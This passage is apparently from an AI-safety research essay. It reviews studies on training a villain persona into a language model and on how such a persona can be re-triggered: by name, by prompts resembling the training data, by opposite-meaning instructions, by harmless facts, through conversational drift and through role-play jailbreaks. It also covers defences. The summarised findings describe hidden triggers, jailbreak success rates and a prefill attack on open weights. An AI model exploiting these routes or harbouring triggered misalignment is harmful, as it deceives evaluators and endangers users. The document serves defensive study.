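Only part of that ability was self-knowledge. *Split Personality Training* estimated how much by swapping the neutral and tempting prompts in the test data. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when a Gemma model had trained on its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on another model's answers and so had no hidden reasoning to recall. The paper attributes 4.5 of the 9.2 points to clues in the prompts and the other 4.7 to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning, but calls this a rough approximation.

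The reviewer was poor at spotting invented statistics unless its training had covered them. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly needed only about four attempts on average to make it approve a harmful answer. Most of the figures come from a single deliberately corrupted model.

A developer of foils could use a similar adapter to check what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained one to make a model describe its hidden habits in plain English. It uses the difference between the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data and on neutral requests. It detected all seven habits tested in versions of Qwen3-14B, including some that appeared only under a narrow trigger. An earlier adapter, meant to work on any model without further training, missed some of the habits and nearly always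 reported a false one instead.

Giving Merrick his own adapter would keep him from changing the assistant, but it would also keep the assistant from learning anything from him. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the full paper on the frozen adapters described earlier, offers a way around this. In effect, Merrick's frozen adapter is attached during training to account for the flattery while the assistant learns the sums, and it is removed before the assistant is deployed.

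Across nine set-ups and five model families, this method was among the best of those compared at keeping wanted traits while suppressing unwanted ones. It also created far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did, although one of its two variants created substantially more than the basic version. Unlike a prompt, the frozen adapter can supply a behaviour that the original model could not produce on request. But the developer first needs training data that isolates the unwanted trait, which for flattery means separating the warm manner from the false assessment.

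## How easily can a trained villain be called up?

A label that keeps Merrick's flattery out of the assistant's behaviour also gives people a way to bring it back. A user might ask for Merrick by name, or a company's system prompt might happen to resemble the text that introduced him in training. Over a long conversation, the model might also shift gradually from the assistant's character to one like Merrick's. A foil is supposed to misbehave under its own name, but a developer wouldn't want it to appear at other times.

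### Asking by name

Training a villain adds little risk if anyone can already get the same villain with a short prompt. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Personascope* (2026), a project that measures how fully a model takes on a character and how much its behaviour changes as a result. They turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in four ways: putting facts about him in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning that tied the character to a formatting tag, and a two-sentence system prompt.

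All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from facts refused and the other three gave advice. The two-sentence prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, although fine-tuning changed the model's values more on a few tests. The version tied to a tag took on the character less deeply than the ordinary fine-tuned one, even with the tag present.

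Claude Haiku 4.5 was much harder to convert. With a system prompt, it scored 0.35 for depth of adoption, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. It rarely refused to discuss its identity and mostly carried on as the assistant. These scores are rough, since most come from eight samples per question and some changed a lot with the wording. A reader also pointed out that *Open Character Training* found a large gap between prompting and fine-tuning when users try to break the character.

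If the result holds, a trained Voldemort would give users of a permissive model little that they couldn't already get, but training one into a model that resists villains would create a new weakness. Merrick appears in no book, so his name alone would give an untrained model nothing to imitate. To judge the added risk, a developer has to give the original model the same prompt and compare the responses.

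### Prompts that resemble the training data

People can also call up trained misbehaviour by accident. In conditional misalignment, a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training examples. *Conditional misalignment* examines three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable or expected.

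To test mixing harmful and safe training data, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. A GPT-4o model trained on a set in which one recipe in five was poisonous gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Mentions of the sea had come to trigger bad behaviour in general, as well as poisonous recipes.

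| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | an order to answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | the same order | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | the same order | near 0% | 0.4% |
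| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | a request for class materials | near 0% | 7.1% |

The two mixtures with insecure code are the most worrying. A little helpful chat was enough to make the model look safe in ordinary tests, but even four times as much helpful chat as insecure code hardly reduced the misalignment triggered by the cue. The cue still produced detectable misalignment when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. The thresholds that Wang and colleagues found for unlabelled mixtures may therefore understate the risk.

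Training on good examples afterwards worked much better, though it didn't remove the problem completely. The teaching result qualifies the original finding that requests of this kind prevent broad misalignment. The effect also depends on the model, and GPT-4o showed almost none of it.

Something similar happened in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments. After safety training, a model that had learned to cheat behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of its earlier misalignment remained on some tests where it worked as an agent.

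### Instructions with the opposite meaning

Inoculated models had the least predictable triggers. After training on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 did not, and neither did a version trained on secure code.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The inoculation prompt used during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. Most of the models trained with inoculation did so at most 1% of the time when they had no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt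 any unexpected characters", also made the models call themselves Hitler in many cases. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others call themselves Hitler 90% of the time, although all of them had received the same training.

A bank might therefore write "You are a consultant who never flatters clients" and get Merrick. The contrast examples that order the model not to act as Merrick should help with this case. The wording of the inoculation prompt also matters. When the researchers used one about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, only prompts very close to it brought Hitler back.

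Two changes to the training reduced the problem. The first was on-policy training, which trains the model on answers it wrote itself. Here the bad behaviour was giving confident wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. However, on-policy training did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

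The second change was to include the written reasoning behind each wrong answer. This reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may help by giving an innocent motive for each wrong answer, such as that the user wanted one. But removing the reasoning and keeping only the empty markers around it still lowered the rate to 6.3%, so the format may account for much of the improvement.

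A developer could apply both changes to a foil by having the model itself write Merrick's replies and his reasons for flattering the client. Reinforcement learning usually includes both features, which is encouraging for a foil trained that way. However, the experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

### Finding the triggers

Since prompts with opposite meanings can have the same effect, reading a prompt is a poor way to tell whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked at the model's internal activity instead. They inoculated two Qwen models against several kinds of bad advice, then measured how close each test prompt brought the model to its state during training. For a prompt *t*, their main score was

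*a*(*t*) = average over questions *q* of cos( *h*(*q*, *t*), *μ* )

*h* is the model's internal activity at one layer just before it answers, and *μ* is the average of that activity over the inoculated training examples. In the smaller model, the score had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for a measure of how similar the prompts' text was. In the larger model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

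When the trained habit was writing in capitals, the internal score did just as well, while text similarity was useless. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the strongest correlation, so the figures may be somewhat inflated, and they do not show that internal similarity causes the misbehaviour. Still, the score can be computed without generating any answers, so a developer could check thousands of customers' system prompts for ones that bring the model close to Merrick.

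### A switch that was already there

In the smaller of those models, misaligned answers rose from 1.2% with no system prompt to 48.1% with the evil inoculation prompt restored. An untrained model may also behave badly when told to be evil, so the rise doesn't necessarily reveal hidden malice.

An informal experiment in 2026 made that comparison. The experimenter fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using either the evil prompt or irrelevant facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." The table shows the rate of misaligned answers to eight standard questions.

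| Training prompt | Trained model, no prompt | Trained model, training prompt restored | Untrained model, same prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A malicious, evil assistant | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

Both models trained with an added prompt had learned the bad medical advice but gave it mainly when that prompt was present. A judge scored medical answers from 0 to 1 for similarity to the bad advice. A model trained without any added prompt scored 0.77, while the model inoculated with the evil prompt scored 0.05 without the prompt and 0.79 with it. The experimenter also found an internal direction that accounted for much of the misalignment, since removing it from the badly trained model cut the misalignment rate from 24.9% to 3.9%. Restoring the training prompt moved the inoculated models about halfway back towards the badly trained one along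 this direction, whether or not the prompt had a relevant meaning.

The evil prompt gave an attacker nothing new, because the untrained model behaved just as badly under it. Training with the fact about Iceland, however, created a new, broad trigger. Four other factual statements that had not appeared in training, including one about the number of keys on a piano, raised misalignment to between 17% and 24%, while an instruction to use complete sentences did not. Companies routinely put facts such as today's date in their system prompts, so a trigger like this could go off constantly.

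This suggests that a plain description of a foil's fault is a better label than an arbitrary tag, but the experiment used one small model that readily turns evil when told to. In a model that resists such prompts, as Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted Voldemort, a villainous label could create a new weakness too. The truth-seeking prompt also worked on a GPT-4.1 model inoculated with the same evil sentence, so a meaningful label doesn't guarantee a narrow trigger.

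Most models will presumably flatter if the system prompt includes Merrick's description, which is an instruction to call every plan excellent. His name has almost no connection to flattery except what the model learns in training. If the name always appears with the description in the training examples, the model has less reason to respond to the name alone, though it may still learn to.

### Harmless facts that add up to a villain

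Training can call up some villains without naming or describing them. The Hitler data came from earlier work by Jan Betley's team on what they call weird generalisation, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour far outside it. The data had 90 questions and answers, including one that gave Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer was harmless and fitted many people, but together they fitted only Hitler. After the training, GPT-4.1 could take on Hitler's identity and some of his views, though no example had mentioned either.

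The persona selection model's arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose each fact is *r* times as probable if the speaker is a particular villain than if it is anyone else. If the facts are otherwise independent, then after *k* of them

odds of the villain = starting odds × *r*^*k*

With invented starting odds of one in a million and *r* equal to 10, four facts bring the probability to only 1%, six to 50% and eight to 99%. The character seems to change little at first, then changes abruptly. A filter that examines one fact at a time would find nothing to remove.

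The same thing can happen without any training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues put such facts in a prompt for *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), an earlier project by the Personascope team. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler at around six facts, and did almost every time by fifteen. After 32 facts, its average alignment score on 38 varied questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. The researchers think this is largely role-play, since models often recognise that the facts describe someone and answer in character.

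Putting lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names in a prompt had almost no effect, although fine-tuning on them does change a model. A character probably has to be familiar to the model before facts in a prompt can call him up. Nobody could call up Merrick this way from a model that hasn't been trained on him, but the varied descriptions recommended earlier would make him familiar. If those descriptions mention that he wears a suit and charges by the hour, many business conversations will contain a little evidence for him. A pet heron would be stronger evidence but would hardly ever come up by chance.

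The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler only when a tag was present, then added ordinary AI answers to the prompt, such as one explaining that an AI doesn't wear glasses. Identification as Hitler fell from 60% to 0% when these answers also had the tag, but rose to 72% when they lacked it. Good examples outside a foil's label may therefore teach the model about the assistant without weakening the foil, and may even strengthen it. To weaken the foil, the examples have to appear under its label, as in the dilution method.

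### Drifting away from the assistant

Long conversations can change a model's character even when nobody is trying to. To measure this, *The Assistant Axis* had three open models answer the same questions both as the assistant and in up to 275 other roles. Subtracting the average internal activity in the roles from the average as the assistant gives a direction, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character.

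Simulated users then talked to each model for up to 15 turns. In conversations about programming or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant character. They moved well away from it when users discussed their emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The drift may therefore depend more on what the user has just written than on the length of the conversation. The farther the model was from the assistant, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer to the next request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was not the only factor, because a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that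 was about equally far away.

Characters set by a system prompt tend to fade into the default assistant. In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The characters faded gradually, especially when users brought ordinary tasks, and they refused more unsafe requests as they did. This counts against the fear, raised by the Waluigi effect, that a long enough conversation ends with the villain. But a foil is trained as well as prompted, so it might last longer.

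Merrick is a consultant, one of the roles closest to the assistant on this axis. A conversation that drifts towards roles such as ghost or prophet moves away from him. If the model slipped into playing him during an ordinary discussion of business plans, the measurement might hardly change.

### Would a foil help against role-play jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Role-play jailbreaks do this by asking the model to play a character who would comply. In the tests for *The Assistant Axis*, the rate of harmful answers was 0.5% to 4.5% without these jailbreaks and 65.3% to 88.5% with them, depending on the model.

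A foil could help if the model learned that bad behaviour belongs only to a few labelled characters, so that a prompt to play an unfamiliar villain didn't produce it. The password experiments offer slight support for this, since wrong passwords mostly failed. But training on a foil also gives the model practice at doing in character what it wouldn't do as itself, which is what these jailbreaks exploit. The loss of refusals in Zhao and colleagues' role-play models makes this second effect the more likely one, but no experiment has compared the two.

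The defences with the best evidence try to make a model equally safe whichever character it is playing. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, express the goal as

π(safe reply | *p*, *q*) ≈ π(safe reply | *q*)

for any harmful request *q* and any character *p*. They penalised the model when its predictions in character differed from its predictions for the same request without a character, which are usually refusals:

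L = E[ KL( π(· | *q*) ‖ π(· | *p*, *q*) ) ]

Training holds the first distribution fixed, so the character moves towards the assistant rather than the assistant towards the character. The researchers combined this penalty with preference optimisation on safe and unsafe replies, and with ordinary helpful examples.

| Average rate | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
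| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks using unfamiliar characters | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |

Most of the protection came from the other training, since attacks succeeded only 9.9% and 7.2% of the time even without the penalty. The models also remained almost as good at harmless role-play. A model can apparently keep a character's voice while refusing requests the assistant would refuse.

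That allows a foil with a single fault. Merrick could flatter clients about their cafés and still refuse to help them commit arson for the insurance money. But the same rule cannot cover requests for an opinion on a café, because Merrick is meant to answer those differently from the assistant.

Activation capping acts on the model while it is in use and requires no further training. If *h* is the model's activity at a layer and *v* is the assistant direction, the software replaces *h* with

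*h* − *v* · min( ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0 )

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how assistant-like the activity is. The formula raises any value below the threshold *τ* to *τ* and leaves other values unchanged. The researchers applied this capping to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. Capping reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. It is best suited to characters far from the assistant, so it would probably do little about Merrick.

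### Closing the trigger afterwards

A developer could also train a foil, let the assistant learn from the contrast, and then use consistency training to stop the foil's label from calling it up. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to a request with and without some addition to the prompt. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies this to jailbreaks by training the model to refuse a disguised request as it would refuse the direct one.

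In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used consistency training to repair inoculated models. They collected about 200 of a model's own replies without the inoculation prompt, when the model behaved well, then trained it to give the same replies with the prompt.

Gautam and Shah report in their summary of the work that the inoculation prompt for dangerous sports advice had brought out misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time in three models. The extra training brought the rate close to zero, while training on 200 ordinary instructions helped much less. The extra training also worked against reworded prompts and characters that only hinted at the bad behaviour, with misalignment of at most 4% across three kinds of bad advice. However, a plainly evil prompt still partly worked on the models trained on medical and financial advice.

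The same method worked against villains built from harmless facts. After training on facts about Hitler alone, Gemma 3 27B stopped adopting any of the 44 test characters, most of which were new to it, and kept its ordinary good behaviour. But none of the methods Gautam and colleagues tried worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it.

Consistency training that taught the model to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. The method also copies the model's default behaviour, so it would spread any flattery the assistant already has.

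Stopping Merrick's system prompt from calling him up would take training on a few hundred of the assistant's frank replies, placed under that prompt. This partly answers the Center on Long-Term Risk's question about deleting a bad character once it has served its purpose. Nobody has checked whether the assistant would keep what it had learned from him. The repair experiments also measured only what the models wrote, so some of the bad behaviour might survive inside them, as it did in the inoculated models trained on medical advice.

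### Hosted models and open weights

The remaining risk depends on who controls the model. With a hosted model, people send messages to a company's servers and have no access to the model's weights. The company can block Merrick's name, delete a secret password from messages, apply activation capping and watch for conversations that resemble his training. Blocking the name stops direct requests, but not a business prompt that happens to resemble Merrick's or a set of harmless details that together describe him.

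Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the company's filters or capping. They can write any system prompt, measure which prompts bring the model closest to its state during training, and fine-tune it further. They can also write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. Gautam and colleagues cite research finding that all the major open-weight models are vulnerable to this technique, which also works on some hosted models. Their consistency training stopped the versions of the technique they tested, but a user with the weights could try to train the weakness back in.

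A developer who plans to release a model's weights therefore has to deal with the foil first. Consistency training changes the weights, so the released model keeps its protection, at least until someone trains it further. If Merrick exists only in an adapter, the developer can leave the adapter out of the release.
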